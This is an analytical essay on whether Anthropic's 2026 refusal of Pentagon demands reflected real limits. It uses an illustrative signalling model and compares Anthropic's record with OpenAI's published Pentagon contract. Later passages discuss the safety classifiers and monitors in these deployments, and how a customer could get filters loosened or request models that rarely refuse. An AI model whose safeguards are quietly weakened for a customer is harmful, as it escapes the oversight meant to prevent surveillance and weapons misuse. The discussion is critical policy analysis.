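In *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026), Nathan Sanders and the security technologist Bruce Schneier make the best argument against taking the refusal at face value. They write that the leading models are about equally good, and that users prefer the best model from one company to a lower-ranked rival only about six times in ten. When products are this similar, brand matters a great deal, and Anthropic's brand is being the moral and trustworthy supplier. A public stand against the Pentagon was therefore "quite possibly worth the cost of the lost contracts". They admire Amodei's stance but call it "primarily posturing", and note that Anthropic knew what it was getting into when it took the Pentagon's money and partnered with Palantir.

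They don't conclude that Anthropic behaved badly. They think companies should posture to win customers, the Pentagon should buy what it needs within the law, and the public should rely on neither. If people object to mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, Congress should restrict them.

George Landrith, who runs the Frontiers of Freedom Institute, was much more hostile. His Washington Examiner article, *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR*, argued that Anthropic's apparent defeat had become "a branding coup". He wrote that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that Pentagon policy disavows weapons that fire without human involvement, so Anthropic already had the protections it claimed to be fighting for. Meanwhile, downloads soared and talk of a share offering resumed. Landrith was not neutral, since he had led a coalition letter urging Hegseth to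 cancel Anthropic's contract and treat its behaviour as a supply chain risk.

His claim that the limits excluded nothing would be a serious objection if it were true, because Anthropic would have had nothing to lose by insisting on them. But the talks broke down over the analysis of bulk data about Americans, much of which the government can lawfully buy. And if the limits excluded nothing, it is hard to see why Landrith considered the company a critical national security risk. His point about downloads is correct, but it shows only that the refusal brought in customers, which a sincere refusal would have done too.

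Gregg Feistman, who teaches public relations at Temple University, took the opposite view of the same events in PRNEWS. He agreed that Anthropic was building a narrative, but thought that good corporate communication always does, and that Amodei seemed to mean what he said "in the absence of any contrary evidence". This is a fair warning against treating skilful publicity as proof of bad faith. It doesn't much help an outsider judge whether the refusal was sincere, because a company that refused only for publicity would also take care to leave no contrary evidence.

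### What Amodei could have known

The obvious reply to both critics is that on 26 February Amodei knew about Hegseth's threats but did not know how things would turn out. Claude topped the app chart only after Trump had banned the company and OpenAI had announced its own Pentagon deal, and Anthropic controlled neither event.

Against Landrith, this works well. He inferred a motive from a result, and the result depended on what other people did after the refusal.

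This argument works less well against Sanders and Schneier, who were writing about incentives that existed before the refusal. Amodei could have foreseen that a principled stand would please customers and staff, even if not how much. The weakness in their argument is that they weigh the benefit to the brand only against "the lost contracts" and treat the government's threats separately, as vindictive behaviour. Anthropic had heard those threats before it refused, so they belong in the same calculation. And because the models are similar, customers who like Anthropic's principles can switch to Claude, but a nervous defence contractor can switch away from it just as easily.

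Sanders and Schneier's argument is stronger if the executives thought Hegseth was bluffing or expected a judge to rule in their favor quickly. No forecast or board paper from that week is public, so outsiders can only test the argument with different assumed numbers.

### Three estimates

In the signalling model, a positioner refuses if the reputational gain R exceeds the expected loss L. A constrained company refuses if R + k exceeds L, where k is the harm that signing would do to it. Suppose Anthropic expected to gain the million subscribers imagined earlier, worth $240 million, and 3% more business from everyone else, worth $420 million. R is then $660 million. Suppose also that k is $1 billion for a constrained Anthropic.

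Each estimate of L starts with the $200 million agreement and adds the harm from punishment multiplied by a guess at its probability. The low estimate uses Rao's narrow reading, and the middle one uses his broad reading. The high estimate adds difficulty raising money and buying chips.

| Estimate | Harm if punished | Chance of punishment | L | Positioner | Constrained company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
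| Low | $500 million | 30% | $350 million | Refuses | Refuses |
| Middle | $3 billion | 40% | $1.4 billion | Signs | Refuses |
| High | $10 billion | 50% | $5.2 billion | Signs | Signs |

On the low estimate, the refusal is worthless as evidence, and Sanders and Schneier are right that the publicity could have paid for it. On the middle estimate, it is evidence of a real limit, because only a constrained company would have refused. On the high estimate, even a constrained company would have signed, but Anthropic refused. If it expected to lose $5.2 billion, its k must have been more than $4.5 billion, and the refusal would be very strong evidence of a real limit. But its executives may never have expected to lose that much.

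An outsider who began with a 0.5 probability that Anthropic was constrained, and who finds the three estimates equally plausible, should now raise that probability to 0.67. It should be 0.75 if a constrained Anthropic would have refused even on the high estimate.

These results depend heavily on R. On the middle estimate, a positioner would also refuse if it expected the publicity to be worth more than $1.4 billion, or 10% of Anthropic's annual revenue in February. That is a lot to expect from one news story, but not absurd for a company whose revenue had grown by more than half since the end of the year. Amodei had also called for bright red lines in January, so whatever he would have lost by publicly backing down adds to the value of refusing, as R does. If that loss and R totaled $1.5 billion, a positioner would refuse on both the low and middle estimates. The outsider's probability would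 then stay at 0.5 with a k of $1 billion, and rise only to 0.6 with a k large enough for the high estimate.

Punishment brought publicity, which makes R larger when the government retaliates. If being banned were worth an extra $1 billion in new business, a 40% chance of a ban would add $400 million to a positioner's expected gain, for a total of $1.06 billion. That is still less than $1.4 billion, so the middle estimate holds, but by a fairly small margin.

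The middle estimate seems the most reasonable. The low one holds only if executives expected customers to read Hegseth's threat narrowly, though he had spoken of anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. The high one holds only if they took seriously a break with Nvidia, which would also have hurt the government's favoured chipmaker. If the middle estimate is right, the refusal of 26 February is moderate evidence of a real limit, though a reader who thinks the gain to Anthropic's brand was worth more than a tenth of its revenue can reasonably disagree.

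Anthropic's conduct over the next four weeks may be better evidence. After 27 February it knew the government would punish it. On the middle figures, holding out now meant losing $3.2 billion, more than twice what it had expected the day before. It kept negotiating, but it had still not accepted "all lawful uses" when it sued on 9 March, and Lin did not suspend the bans until 26 March. A positioner would have held out that long only if it was very optimistic about its brand or its lawsuit. However, the government's later argument about secret alterations implied that signing would not have lifted the designation. If Anthropic already suspected this, it had much less reason to sign.

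## Whether Anthropic's other conduct fits its two limits

Anthropic refused the Pentagon in front of reporters, customers and its own staff. Few people were watching its earlier dealings with government customers, so those are harder to explain as public relations. The company has also made other promises that it could keep or break regardless of what the Pentagon did.

### Two years of government contracts

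Anthropic began to relax its usage policy for governments in 2024. Its *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, such as exposing covert sabotage campaigns or giving early warning of military action. The bans on designing or using weapons, on censorship and on malicious cyber operations stayed in place. Late that year Anthropic made Claude available on a Palantir platform cleared for data classified up to "secret". Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* reports that, by public accounts, this made Claude the first large language model to run inside classified systems.

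Anthropic kept loosening its terms. By January 2026 the Pentagon could use Claude for offensive cyber operations, and Anthropic then gave up most of the remaining restrictions during the talks. Its broad ban on weapons had narrowed to a ban on weapons that operate without a human. Anthropic may have traded away the restrictions it cared little about and kept the two that mattered to it. Or it might have given up those two next if the public dispute hadn't made that too embarrassing.

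The record from before the dispute favours the first explanation. In the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Lin found that the Pentagon's terms had prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare "at all times". She relied on Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not dispute although it had good reason to.

A contract clause requires little sacrifice from a company until a customer wants to break it, which seems to have happened by September 2025. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that contractors working for federal law enforcement had asked to use Claude for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens, and that Anthropic had refused to make an exception. Its policy restricted the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. In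 some cases, the contractors had no alternative because Claude was the only leading model cleared for top-secret work.

The best evidence for Anthropic on the prior-record test is that it turned customers away five months before its public refusal. The story came from two annoyed officials, and Anthropic declined to comment even though it was on a publicity tour in Washington at the time. A company that wanted credit for the limit would probably have taken the chance to explain it.

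The refusals cost Anthropic little direct revenue, since it was offering its services to federal agencies for $1, though contractors presumably paid more. But the refusals annoyed the White House. The officials suspected Anthropic of enforcing its rules selectively, for political reasons, and complained that the policy never defined "domestic surveillance". If they were right, the refusals are evidence of hostility to the Trump administration more than of a real limit. But the exceptions Anthropic wrote in 2024, while Joe Biden was president, covered only foreign intelligence.

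Outsiders can't check whether other agencies got better terms. Anthropic's usage policy lets it "tailor use restrictions" for some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* points out that nothing requires the company to disclose these exceptions. An undisclosed waiver for one agency would be strong evidence against Anthropic, but the public would be unlikely to learn of it.

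### How much the limits rule out

The two limits are narrow. Anthropic objects to surveillance of Americans, and Amodei wrote in his February refusal that the company supports lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work. The objection also covers only "mass" surveillance, a term that is hard to define. Emelia Probasco of CSET told Scientific American that "whole armies of lawyers" were trying to interpret the phrase "illegal surveillance of Americans". When Edward Snowden revealed that the US government was collecting phone records in bulk, officials argued that records of who called whom deserved less protection than what people said. A department that interpreted Anthropic's clause similarly could carry out a great deal of surveillance without admitting a breach.

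The weapons limit is more clearly defined, because it covers systems that select and attack targets with no human involved. But it would not cover a system whose targets a human approves, even if the human spent only seconds on each one. Peter Asaro, who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, pointed to two Israeli systems, Lavender and Gospel, which reportedly use AI to generate long lists of targets that a human then approves.

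The weapons limit may also be temporary. Amodei defended it mainly by arguing that today's models are unreliable, and he offered to work with the department to improve them. He added that such weapons need oversight and guardrails that don't exist yet, so a better model alone might not satisfy him. But he didn't specify an error rate or test that a future system would have to meet. If Anthropic drops this limit in two years and says Claude has become reliable enough, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the technology improved or the company gave in. Publishing a standard now would make that much easier.

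A bigger objection is that the limits ruled out nothing the Pentagon wanted. On the day Amodei refused, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the department had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he said was illegal, or in developing weapons that operate without human involvement. In the same post, quoted in NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards*, he demanded to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". If he was right, Anthropic was risking a contract to prevent uses the department didn't intend.

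If so, the department could have written the limits down without giving anything up, but it refused. Asaro offered two explanations for the complaint that the limits left too much grey area. The charitable one was that nobody can define surveillance in the age of AI. The other was that officials wanted to do what the limits prohibited and didn't want to say so.

The refusal to write the limits down doesn't prove the second explanation. A buyer can reasonably turn down a clause against something it never intends to do, because the clause might force it to argue with the supplier about borderline cases in the middle of an operation. Parnell gave roughly this reason when he wrote that no company would dictate how the department makes operational decisions.

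Parnell and Amodei also meant different things by surveillance. Parnell meant surveillance that is already illegal, while Amodei included the lawful analysis of bulk data, over which the talks reportedly broke down. Anthropic therefore passes the real-exclusion test on surveillance. It does less well on weapons, where the Pentagon may have wanted only to keep its options open, although it evidently valued that option even if it had no plans to use it.

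### What the two courts saw

The Northern District of California treated Anthropic's limits on Pentagon work as purely contractual, while the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit stressed the restrictions built into Claude. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) also reported that Anthropic restricted both uses through safeguards in the models and through the contract.

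Both courts can be right partly because training and contracts restrict different things. Anthropic has trained Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude on what it calls a constitution, a set of general principles including respect for privacy and political freedom. A model trained this way will sometimes refuse a government user, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found.

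Claude can tell from a request whether it is about a pathogen, but Anthropic's two limits depend mostly on facts outside the request. If Claude is asked whether an image shows a tank, it may be unable to tell whether an analyst will read the answer or a missile will act on it. Training on privacy might lead Claude to refuse some requests that breach the surveillance limit, but it would miss others and block some that the contract allows. So the appeals court had reason to say that Claude might refuse a task, and Lin had reason to say that Anthropic couldn't enforce its policy through such refusals.

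Anthropic does have some power over future models. Bot Mutiny reported that the company told the appeals court it had no remote "kill switch", and that the judges answered that it shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version and the department can't keep using systems "trapped in amber". Anthropic could respond to a breach by refusing to supply the next model, and the old one would gradually fall behind. That is a real sanction, but it is slow and depends on Anthropic learning of the breach.

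The closest thing to a test came in January 2026, when US special forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Scientific American, the Wall Street Journal reported that the forces had used Claude through Palantir. An Anthropic executive had to ask Palantir whether this was true, because Anthropic depended on the contractor to learn how the military was using its model. This was apparently the questioning that Michael complained about in his memorandum, and part of the government's reason for punishing Anthropic.

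The appeals ruling may discourage other suppliers from trying to enforce a limit. The majority held that a supplier can be a supply chain risk under the 2018 law without any bad motive. In dissent, Judge Henderson wrote that on this reading a contractor becomes a risk if it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the department finds unreasonable. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes her; CCIA is a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. If the ruling stands, a supplier will be safer with a limit it can't enforce, so such limits will become more common. A company's agreement to one will then be weaker evidence of what it would have accepted without the threat of being labeled a risk.

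Anthropic does about as badly on the enforcement test as any supplier that hands over a model. That is a reason to think its limits are less binding, but it is weak evidence about its sincerity, because Anthropic had been asking for more control than the Pentagon would accept from anyone.

### The promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline, Anthropic weakened its best-known safety commitment. The timing was probably a coincidence, since the new policy was long and did not concern military contracts.

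The commitment was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks that Anthropic first published in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous their abilities were and set out the protections each level needed. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if a model's abilities outran its safety procedures.

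Version 3.0 dropped that promise and no longer requires a delay if Anthropic thinks it has lost its lead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies instead on a safety roadmap and risk reports, with provisions for outside review. It moves what the company will do about competitors into an appendix.

Anthropic argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace while responsible ones fell behind (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The company said it had hoped the industry would come to agree about the risks, but this hadn't happened. An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member wrote that the new system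 gave the company more flexibility than binding it in advance.

That is a fair argument about consequences, since if four companies are racing and one stops, the other three may reach the same point a few months later with less care. But it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and took credit for it, and the danger that the pause was meant to prevent remains. What changed was how much Anthropic expected to lose by keeping its word, so the company fails the durability test on this commitment. The board member's phrase is also revealing, because a company ties its hands so that it can't be flexible later.

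Anthropic changed the policy openly. It publishes each version, with marked-up copies of recent ones, and it issued three more between April and the end of May. Outsiders can compare the versions line by line, which they can't do with the exceptions Anthropic grants to governments.

On 18 November, the day Anthropic priced its shares, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused it of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited its broken promise to pause, The Next Web reported. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. They included both safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster, so they can't all have wanted the same thing from Anthropic.

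Anthropic had already defended the change in February, when it argued that a careful company does more good by staying among the leading AI developers than by dropping out. If that is correct, signers who want a pause should direct their demand at governments, which could impose one on everybody. But Anthropic could use the same reasoning to excuse almost any compromise that kept it competitive, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a company believes this argument or just finds it convenient. Neither the statement nor the defence establishes what Anthropic would do for the Pentagon, so someone could sign the statement and still think the refusal was sincere.

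### Gulf money and Chinese customers

Anthropic had also avoided money from some authoritarian governments. It had turned down Saudi investment, according to The American Bazaar, citing CNBC. Then, in a 2025 Slack message obtained by WIRED, Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, even though it would enrich dictators. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes him as explaining that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

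Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic in September 2025, in February 2026 and again later that year, according to Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. Anthropic named MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, as one of the leaders of its $30 billion round in February 2026. The UAE's national security adviser chairs MGX, which also owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026).

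Amodei wrote the message for employees, although he may have expected it to leak, and he told them plainly that he was giving up a principle because the company needed capital. That makes him look more candid and less firm. It also means an outsider might expect him to have told staff if he had decided to give up the limits on military use.

Amodei wrote in his February statement that Anthropic had forgone "several hundred million dollars in revenue" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If the figure is right, Anthropic gave up more than the Pentagon agreement was worth. But he gave the figure while trying to persuade American officials and readers that Anthropic was patriotic, and he didn't say what period it covered.

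The decision also served Anthropic's interests in a way that refusing the Pentagon didn't. The Pentagon had listed some of these firms as Chinese military companies, so keeping them as customers would have risked trouble with the US government. Cutting them off also fitted Anthropic's campaign for strict controls on chip exports to China. A company with no principles about China might have done the same, so the decision is weak evidence that Anthropic is generally willing to lose money for a principle.

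Taking Gulf money while refusing Chinese customers isn't necessarily inconsistent. A Chinese military company could use Claude against the United States, while a minority investor gets profits and perhaps some influence. But if the principle was that autocrats shouldn't gain from powerful AI, Anthropic applied it to China, which pleased Washington, and dropped it for Gulf investors because it needed the money.

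### Does one broken promise count against another?

A company may keep one promise and break another because it cares more about the first, or because the first costs less to keep. Suppose that k, the harm to Anthropic of breaking its word, was $3 billion for both the pause and the military limits. On the middle estimate, refusing the Pentagon had an expected loss of $1.4 billion, which is less than k, so Anthropic would refuse. If a pause let rivals take half of Anthropic's business for a year, it would lose about $7 billion at February's rate of sales. It would then drop the promise to pause, unless keeping it brought more than $4 billion in goodwill. So a company equally attached to both commitments could have refused the Pentagon and dropped the promise to pause, as Anthropic did.

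The dropped pause still suggests that k is finite. Anthropic gave up the pause and its objection to Gulf money for the same reason, to keep up with its competitors, so an outsider should count these reversals as one piece of evidence about how the company behaves when a principle threatens its place in the race. That evidence suggests it would also give up the two limits if keeping them threatened that place.

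Hegseth's order to contractors came close to such a threat, and Anthropic held out for a month until a judge suspended the order. On 5 March, the day after the company received the designation, Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) still described Anthropic's two exceptions as part of any deal.

Some invented figures show how the evidence combines. The refusal raised the probability that Anthropic was constrained from 0.5 to 0.67 if all three cost estimates were equally plausible. If a constrained company would have turned away the law enforcement contractors 60% of the time and a positioner 30% of the time, the probability rises to 0.8. If a constrained company would also have dropped the pause and taken the Gulf money 60% of the time, and a positioner 80%, it falls to 0.75. Someone who thinks that executives treat all their promises alike might put the chance of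 a constrained company dropping the pause and taking the money at 30% instead of 60%, which would lower the final probability to 0.6.

The argument most likely to lead Anthropic to give up its military limits is the one it made against pausing training alone. By February, OpenAI, Google and xAI had already agreed to loosen their safeguards on the Pentagon's unclassified systems, so Anthropic could have said that its refusal would only hand the work to less careful suppliers. It refused anyway, two days after publishing the argument about pausing. It could defend treating the two cases differently, because a company that stops training falls behind everywhere, while one that refuses two uses can still compete for other customers. But it could later use the argument about pausing to justify dropping the limits.

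The terms on which the National Security Agency uses Mythos would be better evidence than any of this. They would show whether Anthropic held an important customer, one whose business is surveillance, to its limit on spying on Americans, or gave up the limit in private while defending it in court.

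## OpenAI's Pentagon contract: what published terms show

OpenAI published part of its Pentagon contract a day after announcing the deal, so outsiders can compare the company's red lines with the published terms. It announced the deal on 27 February 2026, hours after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly backed Anthropic earlier that day for standing firm.

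OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. OpenAI thought the deal had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater" in his memo to staff.

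OpenAI was comparing its deal with Anthropic's original contract, not with the terms Amodei had refused. It is hard to accept that OpenAI's wording is stricter, because Judge Lin found that Anthropic's terms had prohibited its two excluded uses "at all times", while OpenAI's published limits mostly depend on existing law. OpenAI has a better case on technical control, since it planned to keep running its own safety software while the Pentagon used its models.

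Until 2024, OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses, as Biddle recalls. By July 2025, the company had a Pentagon contract to build prototypes for purposes that included "warfighting". OpenAI does about as badly as Google on the prior-record test, because it gave up a general ban, took defence work, and then announced narrower limits.

### Two ways to write a limit

The term "The system shall not be used for X" bars the customer from X even where X is legal. Adding "where the law forbids it" narrows the ban to uses that were already illegal. A company can describe either version to the public as "no X". The narrower version has some value, because an illegal act then also breaches the contract and may let the supplier end it. But it still allows X wherever X is legal, so it fails the real-exclusion test.

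A reader can test whether a company's limit is real by crossing out everything the law already prohibits and seeing what remains. The result depends on who decides what the law prohibits. OpenAI's contract begins by allowing "all lawful purposes" and ties its limits to statutes and Pentagon policies. The procurement law scholar Tillipman (2026) writes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that this leaves interpretation with the government. If OpenAI disagrees, it can start a dispute, which may end months or years after the use it objected to. Anthropic had reportedly wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself.

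### Location data bought from brokers

Data brokers sell records of where people's phones have been, and the Pentagon buys large commercial datasets that include data on Americans. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that electronic location tracking required a warrant. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) reports that the executive branch has never published its reasons for thinking it can buy such data without one, and that no independent court has reviewed the practice. Whether these purchases count as "lawful" therefore depends largely on what government lawyers have concluded in private.

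OpenAI's original Pentagon contract probably would not have stopped a military command from buying location records and asking the company's model which Americans regularly visit a foreign consulate. Under the contract, intelligence work involving private information had to comply with the Fourth Amendment, the surveillance statutes, and Pentagon directives that require a foreign intelligence purpose. The contract also banned "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". But the command could argue that records anyone can buy are not private, that a search with a defined purpose is not unconstrained, and that government lawyers consider the purchase legal.

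OpenAI and the Pentagon added language to their contract on 2 March, after protests from users and employees. It bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon also accepted that this prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". This is a real improvement because it appears to prohibit the consulate search, in which the command would deliberately use purchased data to monitor Americans.

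The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave a large gap. Laperruque cites US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of those users were American, the command acquired location data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without deliberately tracking any of them. EFF calls such qualifiers "weasel words" and notes that the government has long described its mass surveillance of Americans as incidental. The drafters could have defined domestic surveillance to include information about Americans that a search would foreseeably turn up, one of the fixes Tillipman suggests.

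Laperruque explains that the government has also long applied the word "surveillance" only to collecting data, not to searching data it already holds. The amended clause mentions "use", which suggests that it covers searches too, but the laws named in the contract don't generally define "tracking" or "monitoring". The new language opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which could either reinforce the ban or limit it to what those laws already prohibit. Tillipman leans towards the second reading.

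The likely results for four cases are:

| What the command does | Original text | Amended text |
|---|---|---|
| Buys records to follow a particular American | Probably allowed | Probably prohibited |
| Buys a foreign app's records, knowing that some users are American | Allowed | Probably allowed, because the Americans are incidental |
| Searches records it already holds for patterns in Americans' travel | Probably allowed | Open to dispute |
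| Asks the National Security Agency to use the model for any of these | Allowed on the same terms | Prohibited unless the contract changes |

The last row reflects another concession from 2 March. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said that the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency could not use OpenAI's services under the contract (Fortune (2026)). Laperruque considers this meaningful but asks whether an excluded agency could get another part of the department to run its searches. It is also unclear how easily the two sides could undo the exclusion. OpenAI wrote that serving those agencies would require a new agreement, while Altman said it would require "a follow-on modification", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In August the National Security Agency's deputy director said the agency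 wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta (2026), *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The agency has a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing models, so this doesn't show that it wanted OpenAI's models for surveillance.

U.S. Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, is not among the agencies Mulligan named. OpenAI had a $3.5 million contract with it when it announced the amendments, Poulson found in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency*. Paul Nakasone, a member of OpenAI's board, used to run Cyber Command and the National Security Agency at the same time, so there may be little separation between the NSA, which is excluded, and Cyber Command, which is a permitted customer.

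Three days before the amendment, the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic reportedly collapsed over the analysis of bulk data about Americans. Officials could have had several reasons for then accepting OpenAI's clause on purchased data. They may have thought that the word "intentionally" made the clause loose enough for their purposes. They may have objected more to Anthropic than to its limit, as Lin concluded. Or they may not have wanted to lose a second leading supplier just after banning Anthropic. The amendment excludes little that the Pentagon wanted if the first explanation is right, but it may exclude a good deal if either of the others is.

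### Autonomous weapons

The weapons clause bars the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". No law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons, as Senator Elizabeth Warren noted in a letter to Hegseth (Warren (2026)). The limit therefore depends mostly on the Pentagon's own policy.

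That policy is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. Warren quotes its central requirement, that designers build these systems so commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not specify which levels are appropriate, and Warren asked Hegseth how the department decides.

A commander might send drones into a valley for an hour with orders to destroy any tanks they find, with the model picking each target. The commander has chosen the place, the time and the kind of target. If the Pentagon considers that an appropriate level of human judgment, its policy does not require human control over each strike, and OpenAI's clause does not apply. Anthropic's limit would probably prohibit the mission, because the drones select and attack targets without a human. The word "independently" narrows OpenAI's clause further,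 since a model that only recommends targets to an officer is not directing a weapon independently, however quickly the officer approves them.

The contract also cites the directive's rule that the military must rigorously test AI in autonomous systems before deploying it. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026), a clause-by-clause analysis, interprets this sentence as describing existing policy, with no new obligation on the Pentagon. Even if the sentence is binding, it only sets a condition for using AI in weapons and does not ban that use. The published amendments did not change this.

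OpenAI's public red line is therefore broader than the clause. Its spokesperson Nate Evans told Biddle in September that the signed agreement ruled out use "to direct autonomous weapons systems", with no exception for cases where policy allows it. The contract may contain stronger language that OpenAI hasn't published, or OpenAI may be relying on its technical safeguards.

### If the law changes

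OpenAI said that its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the Pentagon would have to follow them even if it later relaxed them. When asked about the phrase "applicable law", Mulligan said OpenAI intended it to mean the law when the parties signed, not the law when the Pentagon acted.

Howard and Versweyveld argue that courts would not read the contract as fixing the law at a certain date. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), savings banks had contracts that required them to comply with "all applicable statutes", and the Supreme Court took this to include statutes passed later. Parties who want to fix the law at a certain date can write a freezing clause, but OpenAI has not published one. Howard and Versweyveld also doubt that such a clause would hold against the US government.

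That last doubt seems too strong. The precedents mainly concern contracts that would have shielded someone from new rules. A Pentagon promise to follow an old, stricter rule when using one company's product would leave Congress free to legislate. But OpenAI would need a clause making that promise, and the published text doesn't contain one. The text gives a date only for the directive, in the sentence about testing. The ban on directing weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date, so it would probably cover less if the Pentagon relaxed that policy.

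The blog Astral Codex Ten points out that the department can change its own policies but not statutes. The parts of OpenAI's limits that rest on statutes are therefore safer, which helps protect the limits on surveillance but does little for those on weapons.

### Safeguards beyond the wording

OpenAI's main defence is that the contract's wording is only one layer of protection. Its models run only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a drone's own computer. It runs what it calls a safety stack, which includes classifiers (programs that look for prohibited uses). OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances stay involved.

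If this works as described, OpenAI does much better than Anthropic on the enforcement test. Anthropic couldn't see the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitor produced, while OpenAI expects to "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". A company that watches all the traffic can also notice patterns that no single request reveals, such as separate questions about each of ten million people.

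Keeping the model in the cloud makes some autonomous weapons impractical, because a drone that relies on a distant data centre is useless if the enemy jams its connection. But a model in a data centre could still choose targets and send the coordinates to a missile before launch. OpenAI wrote that it was "confident that this cannot happen", citing its safety stack, the contract and the law as well as cloud deployment, but cloud deployment alone doesn't justify that confidence.

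The safety stack may also conflict with the contract. Tillipman asks which would prevail if the stack blocked a request that "all lawful purposes" allows. Hegseth's January strategy memorandum suggests that the Pentagon expects the contract to prevail, and Google has reportedly agreed to adjust its filters on request. Altman told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". By that account, whether OpenAI can keep the stack in place depends partly on how much the Pentagon wants the models.

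*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates" in a version of OpenAI's contract, which was among government files released through a lawsuit. Evans replied that this was an early draft, that OpenAI had rejected the language, and that the department had agreed to remove it. If he is right, OpenAI privately turned down something the Pentagon wanted, which would count as evidence under the real-exclusion and prior-record tests.

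The record is confusing, however. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicated that OpenAI had agreed to the contract version with that number. A government lawyer confirmed that the document with the disputed clause was the signed contract, then told The Intercept hours later to disregard the confirmation. The Intercept isn't neutral, because it is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the government's reversal doesn't depend on its neutrality. An outsider should give OpenAI little credit for rejecting the clause until someone produces the signed text.

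The staff with clearances could be useful witnesses, because they may see uses that headquarters can't. But secrecy rules may prevent them from reporting what they see, as with Microsoft's employees in Israel. Their job is also partly to help the customer. An amendment dated 27 February, obtained by Biddle, lets OpenAI engineers work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions".

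### Ending the contract

OpenAI wrote that it could terminate the contract if the government broke it, and added, "We don't expect that to happen." In *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Duffy considers termination the only mechanism that could force the government to comply. Anthropic had also assumed that it was free to walk away, and the government had just punished it for doing so.

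In the model of refusal, a company that terminates a contract, like one that refuses to sign, loses the contract and risks punishment. Before 27 February a supplier might have thought punishment unlikely, but by the time OpenAI announced its deal, it had seen the government ban a competitor. The designation therefore made it less believable, from the first day, that OpenAI would use its right to terminate.

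OpenAI would also have to notice a breach before it could end the contract over it. If it had a 30% chance of noticing a breach and a 20% chance of then ending the contract, the Pentagon would lose the models after only 6% of breaches. A better safety stack makes OpenAI more likely to notice a breach, but no more likely to end the contract once it does.

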